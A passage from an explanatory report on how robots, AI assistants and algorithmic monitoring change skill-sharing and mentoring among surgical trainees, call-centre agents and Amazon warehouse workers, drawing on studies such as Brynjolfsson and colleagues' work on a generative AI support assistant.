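Data from the robots give a better idea of who operates. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* found that senior residents performed 15% of an operation on one measure and 23% on another, while junior residents did very little. The senior residents' share is still small but well above Kristen's 6%, though the specialities differ. Residents' memories are less reliable. In *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024) compared residents' estimates at one Cincinnati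 programme with console times calculated by Intuitive, and found that the residents guessed too low. Surveys may therefore exaggerate the shortage of practice. They also rarely ask the same trainees about open surgery, so they can't show how much practice trainees lost to the robot.

In some specialities, operating time may be a poor measure of how much practice trainees get. Robots for hip and knee replacement shift part of the surgeon's work to planning the operation and navigating the software, according to *Impact of robotic total hip and knee arthroplasty*. A resident could learn those skills without holding an instrument. But in a national survey the article cites, only 44% of trainees with robotic training said that surgeons were giving them increasing autonomy.

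Formal training rules could make practice less dependent on a senior surgeon's goodwill, but they remain uneven. Only 16% of the British and Irish trainees in departments with robots reported a structured programme for learning to operate with them. In *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents*, 78% of Dutch residents wanted nationally organised training, and 84% had received no robotic training in their own operating room. In *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery*, Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues (2026) still found no agreed training pathway for residents in the United States, and set out recommendations for one.

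More automation could make the shortage of practice worse. Experienced surgeons told Beane that robots might soon perform the routine parts of an operation by themselves, which would let one surgeon run several operations at once. In the lung operations, junior residents got what little practice they had on the simpler steps, such as dividing a ligament.

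## Call centres: shared skill, monitoring and replacement

Call-centre agents answer a company's customers by phone or chat, and can finish most of their work without a colleague. They have always been able to work this way, unlike surgeons, who needed a second pair of hands until they began operating from a robot's console. To learn from one another, agents need some other reason to talk and the time to do it. Their employers also record nearly every conversation and its result, so researchers can measure what agents learn more precisely than they could measure learning in a coal mine or an operating room.

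### Asking the best seller in the room

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, tested what stops agents at an American company from sharing what they know. The agents sell television, phone and internet services to people who ring in. The phone system assigned calls at random within each division, so agents there had equally good chances to sell. Even so, an agent who outsold three-quarters of the others brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one who outsold only a quarter. The gap was just as wide among long-serving agents, so agents had not picked up the best techniques through time on the job.

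For four weeks in the summer of 2017, every one of 653 agents in two offices had a randomly chosen partner, and screens showed how much each pair had improved its sales. The researchers then assigned sales managers at random, each with a whole team, to one of four conditions:

- **Meetings.** Agents filled in a worksheet about their recent calls, put the same questions to their partner and wrote down the advice they got. Pairs who handed in their worksheets could have a free lunch together later in the week.
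- **Prizes.** Pairs competed in threes for rewards worth about $50, such as golf vouchers or massages. The pair that improved most won.
- **Both.** Agents had the meetings and the prizes.
- **Partner only.** Agents had a partner and a score on the screen, and nothing else.

| Condition | Agents | Rise in revenue per call over the four weeks | Rise still present 20 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 158 | 24% | 18–21% |
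| Prizes | 135 | 13% | None detectable |
| Both | 174 | About the same as meetings | 18–21% |
| Partner only | 186 | None | None |

These figures come from Sandvik and colleagues' working paper of January 2020. In the published article, the average gain from meetings is more than 15% and lasts at least 20 weeks. Another 83 agents, who worked in an office 600 miles away and didn't know about the experiment, sold no more than before. This makes it unlikely that the other agents improved just because they were being watched.

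Prizes gave agents a reason to help each other, but sales dropped back as soon as the prizes stopped, probably because agents had tried harder for a month without learning much. Agents in the meetings kept most of their gain. After the experiment, agents from the weaker half brought in about $22 more per call if they had had a partner from the stronger half, and about $8 more if they had not. The gap between the two halves had been $26. Strong agents lost nothing measurable by helping a weak partner, and they improved when their partner was also strong.

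The worksheets recorded some of what they shared with each other. About four in five entries contained a usable technique, such as quoting the full price before mentioning the sign-up discount. Most of the rest were encouragement like "stay positive".

Agents had not asked for this help before the meetings, although 93% of those surveyed could name three of the top sellers in their division and they expected advice to raise their sales. They usually had free time between calls. They had also been losing money by not asking, since the meetings raised their pay by $35 to $43 a week. Yet 61% said that when they needed help they always or usually turned to whoever sat beside them. One agent, delighted to be paired with a top seller, said she would "never have had the courage to approach him". Sandvik and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was probably social, perhaps intimidation or a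 fear of looking incompetent, though their design could not separate the two. In Freeman News' *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?* (2020), Jason Sandvik said that open-plan offices and communal areas are not always enough, and that managers have to bring about the exchange deliberately.

It is less clear why the gain lasted. Agents may have remembered the techniques, or the pairs may have kept talking. Managers at the company believed that partners kept asking each other questions after the lunches ended, but nobody counted these conversations. The difference would matter once the products changed and agents needed a new sales pitch, because those who still had a tie to a good colleague could ask for help. The company seems to have wanted such ties, since it later used the same plan to pair experienced agents with recruits.

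### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

An AI assistant spares agents the embarrassment of asking for help, because it offers advice unprompted. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large maker of business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and helped small businesses in the United States. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

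The assistant's developers started with GPT-3, a 2020 language model far weaker than current ones. They trained it further on past chats labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, giving extra weight to top performers' chats. They also trained it to prefer replies that showed empathy or pointed to the right technical document. During a live chat, the assistant gave the agent suggested replies and links to send, edit or ignore. It made no suggestions on topics for which it had too few examples.

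Top agents tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution, and an AI assistant can learn this habit without anyone writing it down as a rule. If chats that open with questions tend to end well, training makes the model more likely to suggest a question early in a chat, and a beginner who accepts the suggestion does what a top agent would have done. Some of a top agent's tacit knowledge can reach a beginner this way, but only what appears in the text of a chat. The beginner sees the question without seeing the expert who would have asked it, and can't find out why it was worth asking.

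The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Agents had to attend a three-hour class before using it, and only two people taught the class, so agents started at different times. Managers also spread the members of each team across different classes to avoid disrupting the service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare agents who had just got the assistant with agents who had not got it yet. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about 2 to about 2.3.

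The gains varied widely by skill. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in overall productivity, but they solved a slightly smaller share of their chats and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents with two months' service who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' service who did not. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about could also have changed the wording.

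Managers chose who went to which class, so the study was not a true experiment. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen agents who handle returns, refunds and similar problems on its shopping site Taobao. The agents worked faster and got better ratings on average, and the weaker ones gained most. But customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back.

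Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the way these top agents worked. Agents on Taobao handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues guess that suggestions distracted the top agents in their own study, or led them to accept an adequate answer instead of writing a better one. In both companies, the assistant did for weak agents roughly what a strong partner had done at the sales company. Strong agents could still learn from a strong human partner, but the assistant did much less for them, perhaps because much of what it suggested was already their own method.

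### What agents kept when the assistant failed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used technical faults to check whether the weaker agents had learned from the assistant or only copied its suggestions. The assistant sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours while chats continued. During these outages, agents still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they first used it. The improvement was small for agents who had had the assistant for a month and larger after three months. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start got faster, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

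This is evidence that an assistant need not lead to deskilling, but its scope is narrow. Outages were rare, and the chats that arrived during them may have been unusual. Length was the only result available for single chats, so agents might have become quicker without becoming better at solving problems. The test also compares agents with their own earlier work without AI, so it can't show how people would cope without the assistant if they had used it since their first day.

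After the assistant arrived, the share of chats in which customers asked to speak to a manager fell by nearly a quarter, from about 6%. Among agents with less than six months' service, the rate of leaving fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are less sure of the fall in leaving, because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay. If it is right, it matters because people who leave within months have little time to form ties and never become experienced enough to teach, and by common estimates 60% of agents in the industry leave each year.

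Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure ties between agents. They had the agents' chats with customers, but no record of how often agents asked each other for help. Customers asked for a manager less often, but that doesn't show whether agents themselves took more or fewer questions to their managers. Any change in ties would also have been hard to see because the assistant was introduced in stages, so agents with and without it worked in the same teams. An agent without it could still get its advice by asking a colleague who had it.

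Agents may also have had less time to talk to each other. With the assistant, they handled about 15% more chats per hour, partly by running more of them at once. Sales agents could hold their meetings without taking fewer calls because they had gaps between calls. If a company uses an assistant to close such gaps, its agents may get better advice from the software but have fewer chances to advise each other.

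### Who gets paid for a good agent's habits

At the sales company, agents knew whose advice had helped them, so they could thank that person, ask a follow-up question or tell others who was worth consulting. An AI assistant's suggestions come without a name, even if they derive from the chats of one excellent agent in Manila. Top agents therefore teach many more people than before and get no thanks for it. They also learn nothing from the people they teach, whereas Sue learned from Jared when he asked her about his drawing.

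Top agents generally get no money for the examples they supply either, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their study. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of an agent's pay. The bonuses depended on targets such as speed and the share of problems solved, and companies commonly raise such targets when too many people meet them. Top agents could therefore face a higher target because their examples helped everyone else catch up. At the sales company, commission depended partly on rank, so helping a colleague carried a similar risk in principle. One conversation was very unlikely to change anybody's rank, but a system that improves the whole lower half of the workforce might.

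A company might be able to answer the complaint about fairness by saying that it has already paid for the chats, and that managers have always copied good agents' phrases into scripts without paying royalties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more worried about incentives. Top agents followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. If they stop working out their own answers, developers will have fewer good new examples to train the assistant on, and it may do badly on new kinds of problems. The researchers saw no such decline during the study, but the product and the questions about it were fairly stable. One manager told them that some call centres now have skilled agents review the suggestions and write better ones. This makes teaching a recognised part of the job, although these agents write for the software and may never meet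 the beginners who use their answers.

### Scoring and coaching

The call recordings that developers use to train an AI assistant can also be used to grade agents. Call centres have practised simpler forms of this algorithmic management for decades. According to a news article republished by Portside, AI systems now grade how agents handle calls and often give failing grades to those who depart from the script.

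There is a good argument for letting software do some of the coaching, because it can review every chat and attach its advice to a particular moment. Managers at the software company met each agent once a week but could review only a few of their chats. Short of time and often untrained as coaches, they tended to point out a weak metric ("you need to reduce your handling time") instead of explaining how to improve it. An agent who took that advice literally might have asked fewer questions at the start of a chat, although top agents ask more.

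Much depends on how employers use AI assessments of calls. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes some employers who used them only for coaching and others who fed them straight into performance reviews. Agents who received them as coaching could compare each comment with what had happened on the call and adopt the ones that made sense. Performance reviews often lacked that context, so the scores seemed arbitrary. Agents at all these employers had seen the AI recommend things they thought were wrong, but those who could overrule it felt more in control of the service they gave. This freedom also matters for learning, because an agent who must follow the script can't test whether another approach works better. Lloyd's *Digitalisation, Algorithmic Governance and the Limits of Workplace Democracy* (2025) makes the related point that rankings in British call centres can conflict with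 workers' own idea of good practice.

Scoring can also change the purpose of a talk with a supervisor. Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre work at McMaster University in Canada, described the change in an interview with Isaacs for *Angry callers, complex calls* (2026). In the past, when a unionised agent handled a call badly, the manager would raise it, and the union could answer that the company had trained the agent poorly or that the agent had a good record. Now an employer that already wants to dismiss an agent, perhaps for complaining about conditions, can search AI-made transcripts for every mistake the agent has made. Even top performers make mistakes, so an employer can build a case against anyone this way. Agents who know this have good reason not to admit mistakes to a supervisor, and a supervisor can't do much to mentor someone who hides them.

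O'Brady also reports that many call-centre workers take medication and that more of them need stress leave. He links this to harder calls and angrier customers, so it does not isolate the effect of monitoring. He cites survey evidence that customers get better service when agents can use their experience and do not fear punishment.

Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece. They cite earlier research in which software for monitoring and assessing workers tightened managers' control and reduced their human contact with staff, and a British trade union survey in which many workers under such systems described loneliness. Their own interviewees were concerned about the technology but tended to blame the company's culture, its business model and their relations with managers. The researchers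 found many of the interviewees through unions and personal contacts, which may have favoured people inclined to this view. Still, the interviewees' view agrees with the coal studies, where men with the same machines got on well or badly depending on how they organised the work.

### Countries with stronger worker representation

If managers decide how scoring affects agents, workers' influence over managers should matter. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2022), Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University, Ines Wagner and O'Brady compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. Worker representatives in both countries protected agents' privacy and some of their discretion, though in different ways.

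German companies have works councils, bodies of elected employees whose agreement management needs on certain matters, including technology that monitors performance. *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (Greco, 2023) reports that the council at the German company obtained a set of standing rules. Management had to consult it before buying new technology, set out its digital plans for the next two years, and use AI in ways that improved working conditions and protected privacy. In Norway, management brought in software that recorded video of agents' screens. After talks with management failed, the union went to the national data protection authority, which ruled the monitoring illegal, and management resumed negotiations.

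The German route is quicker for those it covers, but many German workers have a weak works council or no collective agreement, while Norway's data protection law covers everyone. Greco adds that workers in both countries have much stronger rights over such technology than workers in the United States. Formal rights alone may not be enough. *Algorithmic Management*, a review of the research, finds that German works councils can achieve little on this subject where few workers belong to a union.

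Workers with a union do not necessarily face less monitoring. Equitable Growth (2026) reports that, in a 2024 American survey, union members were 33% more likely than other workers to say that their employer regularly monitored them by automated means. Unions may be more common in closely monitored jobs, or their members may know more about what the employer does. Unions can still limit how managers use the data they collect. O'Brady told Isaacs that some North American agreements restrict the use of performance data for discipline, and that one forbids searching calls for keywords.

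O'Brady's team also studied cases in Germany and Italy where employers may monitor teams but not individuals. Agents there may find it easier to ask for help, because no individual score shows who is struggling. Sandvik and colleagues suspected that individual ranking was one reason agents at the sales company didn't ask each other for help. But the prizes they offered for joint results produced no lasting gain on their own. Team scores probably remove one reason not to ask, but agents may still need an occasion to talk.

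Home working makes such occasions rarer. In November 2023, 84% of Alibaba's customer service agents worked entirely from home, with no colleague at the next desk to ask. O'Brady says that agents at home see less of their colleagues and union representatives, and are wary of complaining in case they lose the right to work from home. Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim (2026) identify management's control over communication between home workers as a threat to their collective voice. Employers can also use that control to arrange for agents to talk, as the sales company did. Software that sets the pace of work can isolate warehouse workers too, even though they share a building.

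### When bots take the easy calls

An assistant that suggests replies leaves a person in every conversation, but many companies now also send customers to a chatbot first. Ni and colleagues describe how this works on Taobao, which received about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats at the time of their experiment. The chatbot looks up the customer's order and proposes a solution from a fixed list. Customers whose problem it can't solve may then go on to a human agent, so agents mainly see problems the chatbot has failed to resolve.

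O'Brady told Isaacs that the same is happening in North America. The AI does "the simple stuff", so most of an agent's calls are about complicated problems that make people angry. Companies also make live agents harder to reach, so callers are often annoyed before the conversation starts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers became markedly friendlier once agents had the assistant, but they studied a different situation. The software company's assistant helped agents whom customers had already reached, while O'Brady's callers had first had to get past a bot.

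Easy calls also give beginners practice. The software company gave chats to whichever agent was free, without sorting them by difficulty, so new agents met the full range. Two topics, payroll and taxes, and account access, made up half of all chats. If a chatbot had handled all of these, the rarest tenth of problems, such as setting up deductions from an employee's wages for child support, would have made up a fifth of a beginner's work. Lave's apprentice tailors began with buttons and hems before they learned to cut cloth, whereas a beginner behind a chatbot starts with a larger share of the harder work.

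This argument assumes that common problems are easy, which is only partly true. On the two most common topics, the assistant saved four to five minutes per chat, or about 10%, which implies that those chats had taken 40 to 50 minutes. The same calculation gives about 36 minutes for chats on the rarest topics. Payroll questions, for example, were common but evidently took a long time to resolve. A chatbot that handled only password resets would remove very little practice in diagnosis, and even new agents know how to reset a password. Beginners lose more when a chatbot can solve every moderately difficult problem, because they then have nothing to learn on between the trivial and the very hard. As chatbots improve, they are likely to take over more of these moderately difficult problems.

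An assistant might make up for some of the lost practice. At the software company, it helped most with problems an agent had seldom met, shortening those chats by 15%, compared with 10% for the problems the agent met most often. A beginner given hard calls from the first day would meet almost only unfamiliar problems and would have the assistant's help with each. It is unknown whether that beginner would learn to manage without it, because the agents who coped well during outages had handled both easy and hard chats, and neither Brynjolfsson and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues varied the mix. On Taobao, customers of agents with the assistant wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures, which saves customers trouble but may give agents less practice in working out a problem from a customer's description.

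Companies may also need fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the assistant alone could have let the software company handle the same number of problems in 12% fewer working hours. Where 60% of agents leave in a year, a company could make a cut of that size in about two and a half months by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. The whole cut would fall on people it would otherwise have hired. Figures on junior hiring in other occupations show the same pattern. But demand could rise if the service improved, because people who now avoid calling because of long waits might call more often.

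Unions have bargained mostly over the jobs themselves. O'Brady says many North American agreements give agents who lose their jobs a right to another position in the company. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* reports that new agreements in Italy set rules for particular technologies, such as AI agents in contact centres. A union could bargain for a similar rule giving trainees a share of the simple calls, though the company would have to accept slower answers to questions that a chatbot could settle at once.

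The alternative is to teach beginners on hard calls. Recruits at the sales company spent two weeks in a class, where they listened in on other agents' calls, and then up to four weeks taking calls with a training manager beside them. That method could also work for hard calls, but each call would take more of an experienced person's time, and the experienced agents would have no easy calls either.

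## Warehouses: robots, pace and isolation

Warehouse workers share a building with hundreds of people but can spend a shift hardly speaking to any of them. How much contact they have depends partly on how they "pick", or collect, the items customers have bought.

Most of the research is about Amazon, which employs about 29% of warehouse workers in the United States, according to Gutelius and Pinto's *Pain Points* (2023). *At the mercy of the market* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether the harsh conditions researchers have found there come from competition for online shoppers or from something else. A warehouse that supplies shops or factories may be a different kind of workplace even if it uses the same machines.

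### Three ways to pick an order

A picker working from a printed list can see the whole order at once and choose where to go first. Where each product has its own shelf, experienced pickers learn the layout, and beginners can ask them where to find things. Pickers pass each other in the aisles all day, and no machine records how long they stop to talk.

Other pickers walk the same aisles but get one instruction at a time. Some wear a headset. A computer voice names a location, and the picker reads a code on the shelf aloud to confirm it. This leaves the hands free, but the picker has to interrupt the exchange with the computer to talk to a colleague. Others carry a barcode scanner, as at Amazon's main Italian warehouse, near Piacenza, which Massimo (2019) describes in *Spettri del Taylorismo* ("Spectres of Taylorism"). The screen shows the shelf's location, the product's name and picture,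 the barcode number and the quantity. The next item appears only after the picker has scanned the current one.

Amazon also stores goods in random places. Alessandro Delfanti, who spoke to dozens of Amazon workers for *The Warehouse* (2021), argues that this takes away workers' knowledge of where things are and makes them easier to replace, according to Abdelbaki's review, *Alessandro Delfanti, The Warehouse* (2022). Random storage also removes a reason to ask a colleague, because an experienced picker knows no better than a beginner where an item is.

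At some sites, pickers stand at a station while robots bring the shelves to them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) describes low blue robots carrying eight-foot-tall shelving units to workers in Beaumont, California. These pickers no longer meet in the aisles, so they may have contact only with the people at neighbouring stations. Workers in the automated engine plants of the 1950s were in much the same position.

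### An hour at a station

For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses in 12 American states and followed three online communities that workers ran. The hour described below combines details from several of these workers into one picker, here named Dana.

Dana scans the barcode on her badge, which logs her in and starts the record of her work. A robot brings a shelving unit, and the screen shows which item to take. She finds it, scans it and puts it in a crate, and another unit arrives. Workers posting online say the standard for a newly hired picker is just over 200 items an hour, and 420 in the busiest season. That gives Dana about 18 seconds for each item, or less than nine in the busiest season. A number in the corner of the screen shows her current rate, which changes constantly.

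Suppose a newcomer at the next station asks Dana how to deal with a badly stowed item, and she spends five minutes showing him. She then has 16.5 seconds for each item in the rest of the hour instead of 18. Five minutes is also long enough for the system to record her as inactive, which workers say happens after two to five minutes. Amazon used to call this "time off task" and now calls it idle time. A manager may then ask Dana what happened, and can clear the record or give her a warning. One worker said that more than two recorded hours of idle time meant instant dismissal.

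Time spent going to the toilet could also count against workers. Pickers had found that the time did not count while a menu was open on the screen, so some opened one before they left. Stowers, who fill the shelves, sometimes asked a friend at a nearby station to come over and stow one item for them, which took about 30 seconds and restarted the clock.

One worker recalled that reaching 99.6% of the required rate still counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse. At 200 items an hour, that is a shortfall of less than one item an hour.

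### What the robots change and what the software changes

The robots determine where Dana stands and how far she is from anyone else. The software and the managers who use it set the rate and the idle-time limit, and they could let her spend five minutes helping a newcomer without moving any robots.

The two effects are harder to separate in practice, because robots also change how fast a person can work. A picker who no longer walks can handle more items, and a manager can raise the rate to match. Gutelius and Pinto cite a study of Amazon's injury records in which sites with more robots had fewer traumatic injuries but more injuries of other kinds. Sprains and strains rose in busy periods such as Prime Day sales. The researchers attributed the added injuries to a faster pace and less varied work.

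*Coercion and Consent under Techno-Economic Despotism* (Miszczyński and Zanoni, 2025) draws on interviews with 78 workers at an Amazon warehouse in Poznań, Poland, where pickers still walked to the shelves instead of having robots bring the shelves to them. One picker said it was impossible to make real friends there because Amazon constantly moved people around and everyone kept to their own route. About two-thirds of the 6,000 or so workers came from agencies, and colleagues kept arriving and disappearing. Software and short contracts were evidently enough to keep people apart, even without the robots.

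Employees' accounts of the Piacenza warehouse, however, suggest that an hourly count of each worker's output does not by itself prevent friendships. Scanners already displayed this count in the first years after the site opened in 2011, and managers set targets of 100 to 150 items an hour. Yet workers made friends and met regularly outside work, and managers encouraged them. The site had 239 employees in 2013. A year later it moved to a building four times as large, and within a few years it had about 1,600 permanent staff. Agency workers could double the workforce before Christmas. Massimo found that personal relations gave way to impersonal management as the site grew, but he relied partly on the memories of long-serving employees, who may have looked back fondly on the early days.

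New machinery also removed some contact at Piacenza. Pickers used to carry their goods to the sorting area, where a team leader checked them. After Amazon installed a conveyor, they only had to put the crate on the belt. Pickers also used to get a short rest whenever they waited for a forklift driver to bring down bulky goods, until Amazon moved those goods elsewhere.

A better test would compare two warehouses with the same robots but different work rates and idle-time rules, as Trist and colleagues compared two coal faces with the same machinery. Surveys can at least show how common close monitoring is. Gutelius and Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon workers at 451 American sites in 2023 and compared some of their answers with those from a separate survey of warehouse workers in general.

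| Workers who said this was so always or most of the time | Amazon | Warehouses in general |
|---|---|---|
| Technology can tell if they are not actively working | 77% | 47% |
| Technology measures their pace in detail | 72% | 58% |
| The company ranks their pace against coworkers' | 58% | 46% |

The gaps are approximate because the two surveys offered different answer choices. Gutelius and Pinto also recruited through Facebook advertisements, which may have attracted people with strong opinions. They weighted the results to match Amazon's workforce by sex, race and ethnicity. Of the Amazon workers, 41% felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, and 44% could not take a break when they needed one. These questions were about monitoring and pace, so they don't measure isolation, but the answers suggest that many workers had little time to help anyone else.

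Ranking can also change how workers see each other. In Poznań, workers talked about colleagues mainly as competitors whose speed raised the norm. At one of the American warehouses, a worker who helped run the picking process admitted that on busy days she sent someone to pick for ten hours and forgot even to say hello.

### What workers learn and what the records miss

Amazon can train people quickly because the scanner directs them from one task to the next. In Huck's *How Amazon sabotages union organising in its warehouses*, Delfanti said that this made workers easy to replace, and that at some American sites an average of three people filled each job in a year. Recruits at Piacenza soon learned to read a shelf's address, and might then do nothing but pick or pack for many months. Unlike the simple tasks given to Lave's apprentice tailors, this work did not lead on to harder tasks.

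Experienced workers do some of the teaching. Amazon used to reward them with shopping vouchers at Piacenza, and after it stopped, instructors still liked the change from routine. An American worker who trained others told Cheon and Erickson that the computer showed no activity during training unless she entered a code by hand. So Amazon can count teaching as work when it is someone's assigned job. Dana was not assigned to teach, so she would have to explain her five minutes to a manager.

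Some work at Piacenza still let beginners learn beside someone with experience. Small teams unpacked the pallets and shared out the contents before the goods reached the stowers. An experienced worker led each team, working alongside the younger members while directing them, and the software did not check every step. The stowers, who handled the goods next, worked alone with a scanner. Managers had organised neighbouring tasks in the same building in quite different ways, which suggests that a modern warehouse does not have to isolate everyone in it.

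Warehouses that use software still need experience. Goods are sometimes missing from the shelf where the inventory lists them, particularly when people are working under pressure. A picker who finds such an error reports it and moves on, and a "problem solver" investigates. Amazon gives this job to experienced and reliable workers and exempts them from hourly targets. The arrangement is efficient, but the picker never sees how the problem solver traces the error.

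Workers also know ways around the system. The official method for stowing was to scan each book, put it on the shelf, then scan the shelf. One stower said that when he had ten copies of the same book, he scanned one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelved all ten together. The computer recorded very fast work, but if he miscounted, the inventory would be wrong and a later picker would search for a book that wasn't there. A picker printed out the barcodes for shelves and products so that she could scan them all from one spot.

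A manager who had never stowed goods might take these figures at face value, but a former stower would probably know what to look for. Managers could also alter the records, and one worker said managers sometimes hid hours to make their own results look better. Overseeing such a system therefore depends on knowing how people produce its data. Much of that knowledge spreads informally, and several workers learned how Amazon tracked them only from colleagues, a manager or the internet.

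Monitoring made workers' ties with managers more valuable. Managers decide whether to accept an explanation for a gap, so some workers thought it important to be on good terms with them. When the system wrongly showed one worker on a break for an hour, a manager believed the worker's account. The worker attributed this to their decent relationship. A newcomer whom no manager knows has less protection against the same mistake.

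### Workers who prefer less contact

Many Amazon workers in Poznań liked being left alone. One stower had failed in a sales job where his pay depended on talking to people, and was glad he no longer had to. A gay picker who had attracted attention at his previous workplace said that at Amazon he could "just disappear in the crowd". Amazon also required everyone to treat each other respectfully, which women, older workers and gay and lesbian workers, among others, particularly valued. For some of them, closer contact in other jobs had meant gossip or public shaming.

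Miszczyński and Zanoni don't take this as proof that the work is good. The same interviewees described exhaustion, injuries and the fear of losing their jobs. Miszczyński and Zanoni argue that new freedoms, including a wage that didn't depend on pleasing a boss, helped workers accept hard conditions. In *Prime suspect*, based on interviews with 46 Amazon warehouse workers, Vallas, Johnston and Mommadova (2022) similarly found that Amazon's control was highly coercive but that the company had also won some workers' consent. According to Miszczyński and Zanoni's summary, it did so through symbolic rewards, workers' gratitude for being hired and the prospect of promotion.

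Workers who prefer less contact still need some way to learn. A worker may be happy to avoid small talk but still want somebody nearby who can explain what to do with a badly stowed shelf.

### Helping each other against the system

Some ties formed because of the monitoring. The stowers who covered for each other needed a friend close by, and the fixed stations helped because a neighbour could arrive in seconds. They also had to trust each other, because one worker was using another's scanner to create a false record. But most of the tricks Cheon and Erickson heard about kept a worker's own rate high, which suited management too, and would not have reduced the rate for everyone.

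In Poznań, one picker often shouted at fast colleagues to slow down, because their speed raised the norm for the whole warehouse. Workers there tried to coordinate against the algorithm but failed because so many were on temporary contracts. Workers had Facebook groups with thousands of members, but Amazon could watch these, and people mostly used them to share information. The ties in these groups were weak and less suited to teaching someone a job.

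Workers at Piacenza first approached unions in 2015, and hundreds of them went on strike on Black Friday in 2017. One of their main demands was to rotate between jobs, which would have let them learn more of the process and work with more people, as the composite miners did. When Massimo wrote, managers still decided who moved and when, and often rewarded workers with a move to a better job. The Polish unions were weaker, and by 2023 had not won a strike ballot at any Amazon warehouse in the country.

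Neither site shows what happens when workers' representatives agree the rules for warehouse technology in advance. The closest parallel is the German and Norwegian call centres, where representatives secured limits on monitoring. Some American states have legislated instead. California's Assembly Bill 701 bans warehouse quotas that endanger workers' health, and New York and Minnesota have since introduced their own rules. Slower quotas would give Dana more time to answer a newcomer's question, but the idle-time rules would also have to allow it.

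### More robots and fewer newcomers

Amazon began building its robot business in 2012, when it bought the start-up Kiva Systems for $775 million, according to Fortune (2025). By mid-2025 it had deployed a million robots across more than 300 sites, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers*. Its sites averaged about 670 employees each in 2024, the fewest in at least 16 years, according to GeekWire's *Amazon's robot workforce hits 1 million*. That average covers every kind of facility, so some of the decline may come from Amazon opening smaller sites.

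Some robots keep workers at a station, but one model, Proteus, moves around the warehouse floor among them. Robots like this could carry goods without keeping workers in one place, although they could also take over the errands on which people used to meet.

Amazon rejects much of the criticism. When a former warehouse worker described isolation, monotony and a constant low-grade panic, the company replied that this was not an "accurate portrayal of working in our buildings" and that it was proud of its safe workplaces. Some of Gutelius and Pinto's survey results are more favourable to the company. Of the respondents, 64% agreed that Amazon gave workers' safety a high priority, and 36% thought it used electronic monitoring mainly to develop their skills, though 45% thought it was mainly for control or discipline.

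Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500000 humans with robots* (2025) reports that Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, has said robots will replace long-standing tasks, not long-serving workers. It also reports on company documents, seen by the New York Times, suggesting that robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Both statements could be true if the reduction, like the possible savings at the software company's call centre, came from hiring fewer beginners. The remaining workers would then have fewer people to teach.

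In Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*, Amazon also says it has trained more than 700,000 employees since 2019 and that its highly automated site in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more people in maintenance, reliability and engineering. Such jobs could create ties between warehouse workers and technicians, and give pickers a more skilled job to train for. At Piacenza, though, permanent posts in the specialist teams grew more slowly than the warehouse. Managers added temporary posts at busy times, and workers went back to less skilled jobs when these ended.

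## Software teams: coding tools, questions and code review

Unlike Amazon's pickers, who can finish an order without speaking to anyone, software engineers at many companies must have a colleague read a change to a program before it goes live. In this step, known as code review, reviewers look for mistakes and suggest improvements.

Code review is also a way of teaching. Suppose a new engineer at an online shop writes code that crashes when a customer's basket is empty. A reviewer can get the fault fixed by asking for an extra check on that line. If the reviewer also explains that other parts of the site often send empty baskets, the new engineer will know to look for the problem next time.

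Reviewers usually write their comments in a shared system, so researchers can count them. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) counted the comments at a Fortune 500 online retailer in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*. Two people normally reviewed each code change, one from the programmer's team and one who knew that part of the program or had other relevant experience. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer had more experience at the company than the programmer. Managers asked senior staff to explain the reasons for their suggestions, but the company didn't reward long comments because people could have earned the reward with superficial ones.

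### What engineers gain by sitting together

Emanuel and colleagues studied whether engineers help each other more when they sit together. Teams that sit together may do different work from teams that don't, so the researchers compared teams before and after the company closed its offices in 2020. Before the closure, some teams at headquarters sat in one building and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Afterwards everyone worked from home, so any advantage of sitting together should have disappeared.

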